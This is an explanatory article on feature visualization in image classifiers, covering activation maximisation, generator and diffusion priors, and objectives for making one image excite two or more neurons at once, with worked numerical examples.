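# Synthesising images that excite several neurons at once, or that fit a sentence or a segmentation map

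## What is a preferred image, and how is one computed?

An image-recognition network consists of many simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. A unit's response to a given image is a single number called its activation. In a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, the last layer has one unit per category, and a high activation of the "candle" unit means a high score for "candle". The units in earlier layers, called hidden units, have no labels. Training sets their weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how each unit responds), and researchers have to find out by experiment what a hidden unit detects.

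In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Such an image is called the cell's preferred stimulus. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) apply this idea to artificial networks in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. A preferred image is one that strongly activates a chosen unit of the target network, which is the trained network being studied.

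One way to get preferred images is to run a large photo collection through the network and keep, say, the nine photographs with the highest activations. This is common practice, but photographs are ambiguous evidence. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images, and the top nine may all show just one of several kinds of image, or facets, that activate the unit. The alternative is to compute an image from scratch. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, argue that if an image computed to activate the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass as well. (This assumes that nothing else in the procedure put the grass there, which becomes a real worry once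 an image generator is involved.)

### The search and its update rule

The usual example network in this literature is CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier trained on about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, in 1,000 categories. It takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, so an image is a list of about 155,000 numbers. Write $x$ for that list and $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit. Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, is the problem of finding

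$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the image for which the activation is as high as possible.

No formula gives the answer directly, so the search goes uphill in small steps from a random image. At each step a computer works out the gradient, which lists for every pixel value how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly, and then moves all the values a little in that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

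Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, which the researcher picks by trial. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does when training a network, except that the image is updated instead of the weights. The search stops when the activation reaches a set level or after a set number of steps. It finds only a local maximum, so a different starting point could in principle lead to a different image.

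For a unit in the last layer, one must also choose what to maximise. The raw score is the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) maximises the logit, because a class can also become probable when the other logits fall, without its own rising much. However, the logits of similar classes rise together. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, possibly even more, so it may not show what is particular to hartebeests. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues favour the logarithm of the softmax value, which falls when the other classes' logits rise. The plain softmax value worked badly in earlier attempts, perhaps because its gradient includes the class's own probability as a factor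 and so nearly vanishes when that probability is close to zero.

### Fooling images and image priors

In the survey's example, the unconstrained search started from a random image and increased the activation of CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like fine-grained coloured noise. Images that strongly activate a unit or receive a confident label but are unrecognisable to people are called fooling images.

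They arise because natural photographs fill only a tiny part of the vast set of possible pixel grids, and nothing in the formula keeps the search in that part. Zhu and Cangelosi give a further reason why the search drifts towards grain. The gradient often has large components at high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), whereas natural images mostly vary more slowly. Each step therefore adds a bit of grain that raises the activation but depicts nothing. A related problem is that a search starting from a photograph can end at an adversarial example, such as a barely changed picture of a school bus that the network now labels an ostrich.

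The bell pepper image is a perfectly good answer to the problem as stated, so the remedy is to change the problem. Researchers subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that is large for unnatural images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a(x) - R(x) \big).$$

Anything that keeps the search among natural-looking images in this way is called an image prior. The word "prior" comes from probability theory, where it means the probability assigned to something before seeing the evidence. Without a prior, every pixel grid counts as equally likely, so the noise is as acceptable as a photograph of a pepper.

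Until 2016 researchers mostly designed such priors by hand. Some penalised extreme pixel values or total variation (the summed differences between neighbouring pixels), and others blurred the image slightly at every step. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step favours patterns that activate the unit without needing one exact alignment. Other methods matched the colours of small patches to those of real photographs, concentrated changes near the centre of the image, or started from an average of training photographs.

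These priors made images much more recognisable, but most of them act on small neighbourhoods of pixels. A typical "bell pepper" image shows several shiny green fragments scattered over the frame and no whole pepper. With hand-designed priors alone, it was hard to tell whether the network had learned only local cues, such as glossy skin, or whether the search was at fault, since adding another fragment pixel by pixel is easier than arranging one coherent object.

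### The 2016 method: searching a generator's code

Nguyen and colleagues published Deep Generator Network Activation Maximisation (DGN-AM) in 2016. The method replaces the hand-designed penalty on pixels with a trained generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The search adjusts the latent code rather than the pixels.

The generator has to exist before any search begins, and making it takes a second network, the encoder $E$. The encoder is CaffeNet cut off after its sixth layer, called fc6, which describes any image by 4,096 numbers. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained a generator $G$ to run this description backwards, so that $G(E(x))$ comes out close to the original photograph $x$. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the training, $G$ had to meet three demands:

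- its image had to be close to the original, pixel by pixel;
- a fixed comparison network had to compute similar features for both images;
- a discriminator, a further network that was learning to tell generated images from real ones, had to fail at telling them apart.

The last of these is the principle of a generative adversarial network, and it pushes $G$ towards sharp, realistic pictures.

With $G$ in hand, the search looks for a code $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, whose image activates the chosen unit:

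$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert \big).$$

The term $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the code as a vector, and penalising it is known as L2 regularisation. The 2016 experiments used a small weight, $\lambda = 0.005$. Each round of the search goes like this:

1. The generator turns the current code into an image.
2. The target network processes the image, which gives the activation of the unit.
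3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit back through the target network to the image, and on through the generator to the code.
4. The code moves a small step uphill, and the penalty pulls it slightly towards zero.

As an update rule, with $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ for the sizes of the two movements ($\epsilon_2$ absorbs the weight $\lambda$), this is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \lVert h_t \rVert}{\partial h_t}.$$

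The weights of the generator and the target network stay frozen, and only the 4,096 numbers of the code change. The encoder is not used in the loop itself, though in the default set-up the target was also CaffeNet, so encoder and target shared their first six layers. To constrain the code further, the researchers passed validation photographs through the encoder, recorded how active each of the 4,096 features normally becomes, and clipped every entry of the code to between zero and three standard deviations. They call this clipping a primitive prior on the code and report that it improved the images substantially.

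The search now adjusts about 38 times fewer numbers than a search over pixels, and changing any one of them alters the picture in a coordinated way. Generators that inverted CaffeNet's convolutional layers, where each feature covers a small patch of the image, again produced highly repeated fragments. Coherent objects came from generators that inverted the fully connected layers, of which fc6 is the first, because these layers combine information from the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that codes from these layers contain information such as the number and positions of objects, which a search over local features would have to determine patch by patch.

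The resulting pictures of candles, table lamps and lipsticks looked far more like photographs than earlier preferred images, partly because the team selected for appearance. They ran a random search over the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognisable it was. Selecting images this way seems reasonable if the aim is to interpret a unit, but the published images are the most recognisable of many that activated their units, not necessarily the ones that activated them most.

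The same generator, trained only on ImageNet, also worked for a network similar in design to CaffeNet that other researchers had trained to recognise 205 types of places. Reusing it avoided the heavy computation of training a new generator for each target. Images were worse for networks with different designs, such as the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. The researchers could not say whether the mismatch between encoder and target caused this or whether gradients propagate poorly through deeper networks.

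DGN-AM's other weakness was that its images lacked diversity. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) call this a major limitation in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* and illustrate it with the cardoon, a thistle-like plant. ImageNet's photographs of cardoons vary a great deal, but nearly all the DGN-AM images show a close-up of a single plant against green, with two or three flowers and small changes of angle. They closely resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most, and searches from different random codes often converge on the same composition. A unit with several facets would thus appear to have only one. The update rule above has no random element after the start, so a search that reaches a peak stays there. PPGN, the successor method in the same paper, adds noise at each step and a learned prior on the code.

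### How researchers do it now

By 2025 DGN-AM was mainly of historical interest, and many researchers had gone back to working without a generator. The main reason, according to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), is that using a generator makes it unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generator.

Zhu and Cangelosi's version is a fair example of the plain method today. It uses the objective and update from 2009, but adjusts Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. Changing one coefficient changes the whole image, which is meant to reduce pixel-level grain. The search randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each of 1,000 steps. Zhu and Cangelosi applied this method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates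 every patch to every other. For the "ladybug" unit, all four networks gave red-and-black spotted patterns. MobileNet, the smallest, produced clusters of repeated ladybugs, much like the scattered peppers of a decade earlier, while the transformer's images were diffuse and harder to read. They report that the search gets harder as models grow.

A refinement called MACO fixes the strength of each wave at the value found in typical photographs and searches only over how the waves line up. Görgün and colleagues used MACO and the plain Fourier search as baselines, and in their comparisons both still gave repetitive patterns on modern networks. Their own method matches a distribution of activations instead of maximising the unit's activation. It takes a set of real reference images for the unit, measures how their activations are distributed in the network's earlier layers, and adjusts the new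 image until its activations follow a similar distribution. This penalises patterns repeated many times, which real photographs rarely contain. For a class unit, the method takes roughly 40 seconds per image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO.

Generators have since returned in a stronger form, the diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Its main network has learned to estimate the clean image from a noisy one. Generation starts from pure noise. The model estimates the clean image, moves a little way towards that estimate, usually mixes in some fresh noise, and repeats until the noise is gone. Guidance changes each step so that the final image better satisfies some condition. If the condition is a high activation, the target network evaluates the current estimate of the clean image, and the gradient of the activation is used to adjust the step slightly to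 increase that activation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use guidance in this way, and they object to seeking the most activating image because it can be unlike nearly everything else that activates the unit. They prefer to sample many images, favouring those that are both natural and activating. Their targets are features inside DINOv3, a recent vision model. A feature here is a combination of units that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. They use features because single units often respond to several unrelated things.

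Zhou and colleagues tuned three methods to comparable activation levels for 100 randomly chosen features. Raters who did not know which method had produced the images then scored how clearly each set of four conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The human average was 2.92 for guided diffusion, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, a method that steers a diffusion model through its text prompt. With only four human raters, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide and the two AI raters also ranked guided diffusion first. Guided diffusion is slower and needs more memory than the methods without a generator. Zhou and colleagues also concede that a natural-image prior can hide evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural, which is a version of the old objection to generators.

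Other recent methods change what the search adjusts. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model that generates images from text. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes gradient ascent on a latent code to visualise features inside a diffusion model, so the image generator becomes the target network. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) avoid a separate search for each image. They train a small network to arrange image descriptions by how strongly they activate the target, shift a given image's code towards the high-activation end, and generate the result with a frozen diffusion model.

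Most of this work still examines one unit or feature at a time. The 2016 paper on DGN-AM tried activating two units at once, but Zhu and Cangelosi say the way units combine and interact remains largely unexplored.

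## How can one image excite two chosen neurons?

The obvious way to activate two units with one image is to add their activations and run the usual search on the total. Nguyen and colleagues report in the supplement to their 2016 DGN-AM paper that one unit often dominates such a search. If the "bell pepper" unit is easier to activate than the "candle" unit, the result is a picture of a bell pepper with no candles.

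If the two neurons have activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the sum $a_1 + a_2$ rises by ten whether each gains five or one gains ten and the other gains nothing, so maximising the sum doesn't require both objects to appear. The step-by-step search probably makes this worse. Each step follows the sum of the two neurons' gradients, so the neuron with the larger gradient mostly determines the direction. Once a pepper fills the image, any small change to the latent code that adds a candle may lower the pepper neuron's activation more than it raises the candle neuron's.

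### Penalising the gap between the two units

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for the difference between the activations:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( a_1 + a_2 - \lambda \lVert h \rVert - \gamma \lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert \big).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the activations for the generated image $G(h)$, and $\lambda \lVert h \rVert$ is the same small penalty on the length of the code as in the single-unit method. The new weight $\gamma$ sets how much the gap matters. (The supplement describes the new term as an L2 penalty, which for two single numbers is just the absolute difference.)

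To see what this does to the search, leave the code penalty aside and suppose that unit 1 is ahead. Then $\lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert = a_1 - a_2$, and the score becomes

$$a_1 + a_2 - \gamma (a_1 - a_2) = (1-\gamma)\, a_1 + (1+\gamma)\, a_2.$$

The gradient has the same weights, $1-\gamma$ on the stronger unit and $1+\gamma$ on the weaker one. With $\gamma = 0.5$ these are 0.5 and 1.5, so a rise in the weaker unit counts three times as much as an equal rise in the stronger one. If the weaker unit overtakes the stronger one, the weights swap.

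In an invented example, one candidate image gives activations of 40 and 5 and looks like a pepper. A second gives 20 and 18 and shows both objects. Their scores are $45 - 35\gamma$ and $38 - 2\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Image with (40, 5) | Image with (20, 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 45 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| 7/33, about 0.21 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 10 | 36 |

The pepper image scores higher under the plain sum. The scores are equal when $\gamma = 7/33$, and the image with both objects scores higher for any larger $\gamma$.

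The last row is a special case. At $\gamma = 1$ the stronger unit has a weight of zero and the weaker a weight of two, so the score is exactly twice the smaller activation:

$$a_1 + a_2 - \lvert a_1 - a_2 \rvert = 2 \min(a_1, a_2).$$

Raising the pepper unit's activation then adds nothing to the score until the candle unit's activation catches up. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the stronger unit's weight is negative, so the search may lower that unit's activation to close the gap. At $\gamma = 3$, an image with activations of 17 and 17 scores 34, while one with 20 and 18 scores only 32, even though both of its activations are higher. A value between 0 and 1 avoids this because raising either activation never lowers the score. Nguyen and colleagues do not give their value of $\gamma$ in the supplement.

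The penalty compares raw activations, which is a weakness because two units can have quite different ranges. Suppose a clear photograph of a candle typically gives the candle unit 15, and a clear photograph of a pepper typically gives the pepper unit 30. An image that gives both units 15 then counts as balanced, but it probably shows a good candle and a poor pepper. A simple correction would be to divide each activation by its typical value on photographs. This would matter most for hidden units in different layers.

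Hidden units pose a further problem because their activations in CaffeNet cannot fall below zero. A unit stuck at zero has zero gradient, however heavily it is weighted. At $\gamma = 1$ the stronger unit has zero weight, so if the weaker unit is stuck, the search could only shrink the code. Class units avoid this problem as long as the search uses their logits.

### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

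For class units one could also maximise the softmax probabilities or their logarithms. This choice matters for a single unit, but it matters more for a pair, because softmax makes the classes compete. Write $s_i$ for the probability of class $i$ and $a_i$ for its logit. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) compare the three gradients:

| Objective | Gradient with respect to the image |
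|---|---|
| Logit, $a_i$ | $\dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$ |
| Probability, $s_i$ | $s_i \left( \dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \dfrac{\partial a_j}{\partial x} \right)$ |
| Log-probability, $\log s_i$ | $\dfrac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j s_j \dfrac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}$ |

The sum over $j$ is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their current probabilities. Subtracting it removes whatever would raise the likely classes together. The second and third gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the factor $s_i$. At the start of a search over 1,000 roughly equal classes, that factor is about 0.001, so the gradient of the probability is about a thousand times shorter.

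People disagree about why maximising plain probabilities gives poor images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the logit because the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of this explanation. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues instead suspect the vanishing factor and recommend the log-probability, which worked well in their experiments.

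Taking the logarithm removes the vanishing factor, but that may not be the whole problem. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report in *Feature Visualization* (2017) that an equivalent trick seemed no better than using raw probabilities, and that logits gave better-looking images. Their report and PPGN's are compatible if the image prior explains the difference. PPGN has a strong generative prior, whereas Olah and colleagues mostly worked without a generator. They say that such a prior fixes the trouble with probabilities, whatever its cause. All of these are practitioners' impressions of image quality, so they are weak evidence.

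The probabilities of all classes add up to one, so if "bell pepper" is at 0.9, "candle" can be at most 0.1. Maximising the sum of the two probabilities is therefore useless for getting both objects, because an image of only a pepper, with probabilities of 1 and 0, already reaches the maximum of 1.

Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product $s_1 s_2$, which is highest when both probabilities are one half. Using the third gradient for each unit and collecting terms gives a weight of $1 - 2s_1$ on the gradient of $a_1$ and $1 - 2s_2$ on the gradient of $a_2$. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these weights are −0.8 and +0.8, so the search pushes the pepper unit down as hard as it pushes the candle unit up. The penalty on the gap, by contrast, pushes the stronger unit down only if $\gamma$ exceeds 1.

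The sum of logs is good at preventing one neuron from dominating, but it does not require strong activations, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If no other class has a noticeable score, the earlier image with logits of 20 and 18 gets probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, even though it looked well balanced. An image with logits of 5 and 5 gets 0.5 and 0.5, so it scores higher, although neither neuron responds to it strongly.

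An image can also produce equal probabilities without containing two objects. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a diffusion method whose "uncertainty guidance" steers the image towards equal probabilities for two categories, such as the handwritten digits 3 and 7. This is meant to produce an image on the boundary between the categories, which people may also find ambiguous. A single shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 satisfies this objective as well as a picture containing both digits would.

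*DEXTER* uses both kinds of sum. For several class units, it minimises the sum of $-\log s_i$, which has the balancing effect just described. For hidden units, it minimises the sum of $-a_i$, which is the plain sum with no term for the gap, so the domination problem should in principle return. The blanks in the text prompt that *DEXTER* optimises could help, because a researcher can assign each one to its own subset of the target units. For each blank, the method tracks which word has coincided with the lowest average loss for the assigned units, and trains the prompt towards that word. With two units and two blanks, one word could correspond to the pepper and the other to the candle, but this does not guarantee that the image generator will draw both.

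### Raising one unit while lowering another

Sometimes the interesting question is how a network tells two similar things apart. For the impala and the hartebeest, two antelopes whose logits tend to rise together, Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their 2019 survey synthesising an image that maximises the "impala" activation while minimising the "hartebeest" activation. The simplest such contrastive objective is

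$$a_{\text{impala}} - \beta\, a_{\text{hartebeest}},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive weight. If dry grass raises both activations equally, then at $\beta = 1$ it adds nothing to the score. What remains should be whatever the network treats as evidence for an impala specifically.

The choice of $\beta$ matters here too. Consider three images, again with invented logits:

| Image | Impala | Hartebeest | Score at $\beta = 1$ | Score at $\beta = 0.5$ |
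|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic antelope | 30 | 29 | 1 | 15.5 |
| Distinctive impala | 22 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| No antelope at all | 2 | −20 | 22 | 12 |

The generic antelope would score highest on the impala logit alone. The image with no antelope scores highest on the full difference, because pushing the hartebeest unit far down counts as much as pushing the impala unit up. With the smaller weight, the distinctive impala scores highest.

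Maximising the log-probability of "impala" is closely related. If hartebeest is the only serious rival, the gradient of $\log s_{\text{impala}}$ reduces to

$$(1 - s_{\text{impala}}) \left( \frac{\partial a_{\text{impala}}}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial a_{\text{hartebeest}}}{\partial x} \right).$$

This has the same direction as the contrastive gradient at $\beta = 1$, but it shrinks to almost nothing once the impala unit is clearly higher than the hartebeest unit. The search then does little to lower the hartebeest unit further, though it also does little to make the impala more distinctive.

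The survey proposes the impala contrast but shows no images from it. The nearest evidence is in the 2016 supplement, where Nguyen and colleagues maximised each class's raw activation separately and then compared pairs of similar classes. In both the synthetic images and the photographs, impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests, and bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than treefrogs. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. The team then maximised the softmax probability for the elephants and got distinctive patterns, but they called this result preliminary, did not show the images, and said that interpreting them would need more work.

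*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of experiment, which starts from a photograph and marks which pixels count for or against a class. Before softmax, the maps for similar classes, such as different dog breeds, look very similar. After softmax they look rather different, including for a photograph whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The paper also notes that a class's probability can fall because there is less evidence for it or more for another class. A contrastive image has the same ambiguity, so both activations are worth reporting, not just their difference.

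The two units can also belong to different networks. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes synthesising images that push two models' responses in opposite directions, then showing those images to people. If one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, a person's answer must contradict at least one of them, so the test doesn't require a correct label in advance. The 2025 diffusion work includes a version of this called "controversial guidance", which aims for an image that the first classifier confidently labels as one digit and the second as another. Both probabilities can be high here because each network has its own softmax.

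### What two-unit images look like

For their paired images, Nguyen and colleagues used the gap penalty and CaffeNet's class units. They combined the "brambling" unit with many partners, and did the same with the "candles" unit, which gave about 30 images for each. (A brambling is a small finch with an orange breast.) The supplement describes four kinds of outcome:

- **A plausible new object.** The colour of one object appears on the shape of the other. Goldfish and brambling gave a red brambling, and spider monkey and brambling gave a yellow spider monkey.
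- **An implausible hybrid.** Gazelle and brambling gave a brambling with gazelle horns. Scuba diver and brambling gave a brambling underwater.
- **One scene with both objects.** Dining table and brambling gave a brambling sitting on a dining table, and apron and brambling gave an apron with a brambling printed on it.
- **An unfamiliar view of one class.** American lobster and candles gave people eating a lobster from a plate, where one might have expected a lobster on fire. Prison and candles gave a prison from outside at night.

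In two more examples from the 2019 survey, exciting the neurons for castle and candles together produced something like a castle on fire, and exciting those for piano and candles produced a candle on a piano.

It makes sense that the outcomes vary so much, since the objective rewards any image that activates both neurons strongly and to a similar degree, whether or not it shows two objects. The red brambling suggests that colour helps activate the "goldfish" unit even on the wrong animal, and the burning castle suggests that "candles" responds to flames without a candle. Both guesses could be tested. For the first, one could recolour photographs of bramblings red and measure how much the goldfish activation rises compared with its level for real goldfish.

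The evidence is qualitative. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the outcomes by eye, do not say how often each kind occurred, and leave readers to judge many of the images because "judging art is subjective". The groups also overlap, since a brambling underwater could equally count as a bird in an unusual scene. The images come from one classifier and one generator, and either could be responsible for a particular blend. The "gazelle" unit might respond to horns on any animal, or the generator might be poor at drawing a gazelle and a finch side by side.

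Pairs of hidden units can combine more easily. Olah and colleagues added a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. Google Research's *Feature Visualization*, a post announcing their article, also shows two abstract patterns combining into a hybrid. A plain sum may be enough in such cases because one unit mostly concerns colour and the other pattern, so the same part of an image can excite both, whereas a bell pepper and a candle each need their own space in the frame.

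Olah and colleagues also moved gradually from one unit to another by maximising $(1-t)\,a_1 + t\,a_2$ for several values of $t$ between 0 and 1. This gives a row of images running from the one that most excites the first unit to the one that most excites the second. Optimising each image separately would tend to put similar features in different places, so the team added a term that favours similar lower-layer activations in neighbouring images, and let the images share some of the parameters that describe them. These additions make the row easier to read, but some of its smoothness comes from them and not from the two units.

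### Do pairs reveal a unit's facets?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that pairing has scientific as well as artistic value. DGN-AM tends to find only one of a unit's facets, but combining the unit with a series of partners forces the search to produce different images that all activate it. In the supplement they argue that this can uncover new facets. The survey lists pairing among several techniques for getting more diverse images, but says that these techniques had limited success and need further investigation.

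But the second object may merely be an addition to the scene. A brambling on a dining table is a new picture, but the "brambling" unit may be responding to the same orange breast as always while the table activates the other unit. If that counted as a facet, every object that could be placed next to a bird would add another. We would learn something about the unit if the new material contributed to that unit's activation, or if the picture showed the bird in a form that the single-unit search never found.

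A removal test would separate these cases. Take the image of people eating lobster, and suppose that the "American lobster" unit's activation is 20. Now replace the lobster with an empty part of the plate, leave the diners and the table, and measure again:

- If the activation drops to about 2, the unit was responding to the animal, and the dinner was scenery.
- If it only drops to 12, the dinner activates the unit without a lobster in sight. That would be a real finding about the network.

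The reverse test, removing the diners while keeping the lobster, is also needed. If the activation hardly changes, the diners contributed little. Any edit leaves an unnatural patch that might itself affect the activation, so each result needs a comparison with an edit of similar size to an unimportant part of the image. Removing the lobster would not show whether a cooked, red lobster on a plate is a separate facet from a live one on the seabed. Testing that would require comparing the unit's activation on photographs of both kinds. Nguyen and colleagues do not report such checks for the paired images.

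Other methods look for facets without using a second unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) recorded the activations of CaffeNet's seventh layer for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class unit's class. They reduced each photograph's 4,096 activations to two numbers, which placed it as a point on a map, and grouped the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started an ordinary activation-maximisation search from that blurred average.

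For "grocery store" this gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bow tie" it gave ties on a white background, on people, and on cats. Each facet here corresponds to a group of real photographs that one can check. But the method needs those photographs, and the researcher decides in advance how many facets to look for. The search starts from an average of photographs, so some of the layout in the final image will come from them.

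In one of its results, CaffeNet classified two of the synthetic "grocery store" images most confidently as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. The search had maximised only the grocery store unit, but each image also strongly activated a fruit unit. This happened because real photographs of grocery stores often show rows of fruit, so the classes overlap in the training data. Maximising a pair like grocery store and fig might therefore bring out a real facet, but there is less reason to expect this of brambling and apron.

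PPGN also produces varied images when it excites a single unit. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues applied it to a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector. The images included human faces and dog faces, but also the windows of a house and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. Because these images didn't also have to excite a second unit, they are more direct evidence about the unit than images made for a pair would be, though the generator still limits what can appear.

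Olah and colleagues instead generated several images at once and added a term that rewards them for differing from each other. For one hidden unit, the ordinary search gave something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The varied set included images with no eyes and with differently curved edges, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. They checked this against photographs that activate the unit and found it broadly right. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

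They warn that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated things, such as eyes. A partner unit exerts the same kind of pressure, but towards a particular object. The check with photographs would work for pairs too. If lobster dinners make up one of the clusters among photographs that strongly activate the "American lobster" unit, then pairing it with "candles" did find a facet, though indirectly.

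## How are images made for larger groups of neurons?

Penalising the gap between two units is manageable, but a hidden layer has hundreds of units. For larger groups, researchers have mostly used one of three targets: the total activity of a layer, a weighted combination of its units, or a complete list of activations for the image to reproduce.

Much of this work studies GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Its hidden layers are convolutional, so each layer applies the same set of detectors to every patch of the image. Each detector is a channel, and a unit is one channel at one position. The layer "mixed4c", in the middle of the network, has 512 channels, so it represents each patch with 512 numbers, called the patch's activation vector.

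### Amplifying a whole layer: DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, described a method that starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a layer already detects in it, without anyone picking a unit to amplify. Two weeks later, the same researchers released their code in *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the method its name.

The accompanying notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximises the length of the list of all the layer's activations, which amounts to maximising half the sum of their squares. The gradient is then

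$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x} \, \frac{1}{2} \sum_i a_i^2 = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x},$$

so each unit's gradient gets a weight equal to the unit's current activation. A unit at 10 pulls ten times as hard as a unit at 1, and a unit at zero doesn't pull at all. Suppose that a cloud slightly excites some units that respond to dog faces. The first steps make the cloud a little more dog-like, which excites those units further and gives them more weight in the next step.

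DeepDream's objective is to activate all the units of a layer simultaneously, as Nguyen and colleagues say in their survey, but the search favours units that the photograph already excites. Squaring the activations also rewards unevenness, which the gap penalty discourages, since activations of 10 and 0 score 100 while 5 and 5 score 50. DeepDream therefore gives a rough impression of what a layer can detect, but is a poor way to excite a particular group evenly.

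The notebook gets good images by randomly shifting the image before each step, keeping the step size fixed, and repeating the search at several scales. Later layers produce complex details, while earlier ones enhance edges and textures.

### Weighted combinations as directions

To study a chosen group, one needs to say how much each unit should count. *Feature Visualization* treats this geometrically. Imagine a space with one axis per unit, so that each activation vector $a$ is a point in it. A list of weights $v$ is then a direction in this activation space, and the usual score for an image is the dot product

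$$a \cdot v = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

Several earlier objectives are special cases. The objective for a single unit has a weight of 1 on that unit and zeros elsewhere. The plain sum of two units is $v = (1, 1)$, the gradual transition between two units is $(1-t, t)$, and the impala–hartebeest contrast is $(1, -\beta)$. Only the direction of $v$ matters, since doubling all the weights doubles every score without changing which image scores highest.

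The dot product has the same weakness as the plain sum, because one very active unit can make up for the others. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore multiply it by the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $v$. It equals 1 when the activations have exactly the proportions of $v$ and falls as the proportions drift apart. The general form of their score is

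$$(a \cdot v) \left( \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \right)^{n},$$

where $n$ sets how much the angle counts.

Suppose $v = (1, 1)$ and two candidate images give activations of $(14, 0)$ and $(6, 6)$. Their dot products with $v$ are 14 and 12. The vector $(14, 0)$ is 45 degrees away from $v$, so its cosine is about 0.71, while $(6, 6)$ points in the same direction as $v$ and has a cosine of 1.

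| Score | Image with (14, 0) | Image with (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product ($n = 0$) | 14 | 12 |
| Dot product × cosine ($n = 1$) | 9.9 | 12 |
| Dot product × cosine⁴ ($n = 4$) | 3.5 | 12 |

The lopsided image scores higher on the dot product but lower on the other two measures. The cosine alone isn't enough, because activations of $(0.1, 0.1)$ also have a cosine of 1 even though neither unit responds noticeably.

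The effect on the search is easiest to see from the gradient of the score's logarithm, which has the same direction as the gradient of the score. It gives unit $i$ a weight of

$$(n+1)\frac{v_i}{a \cdot v} - n \frac{a_i}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

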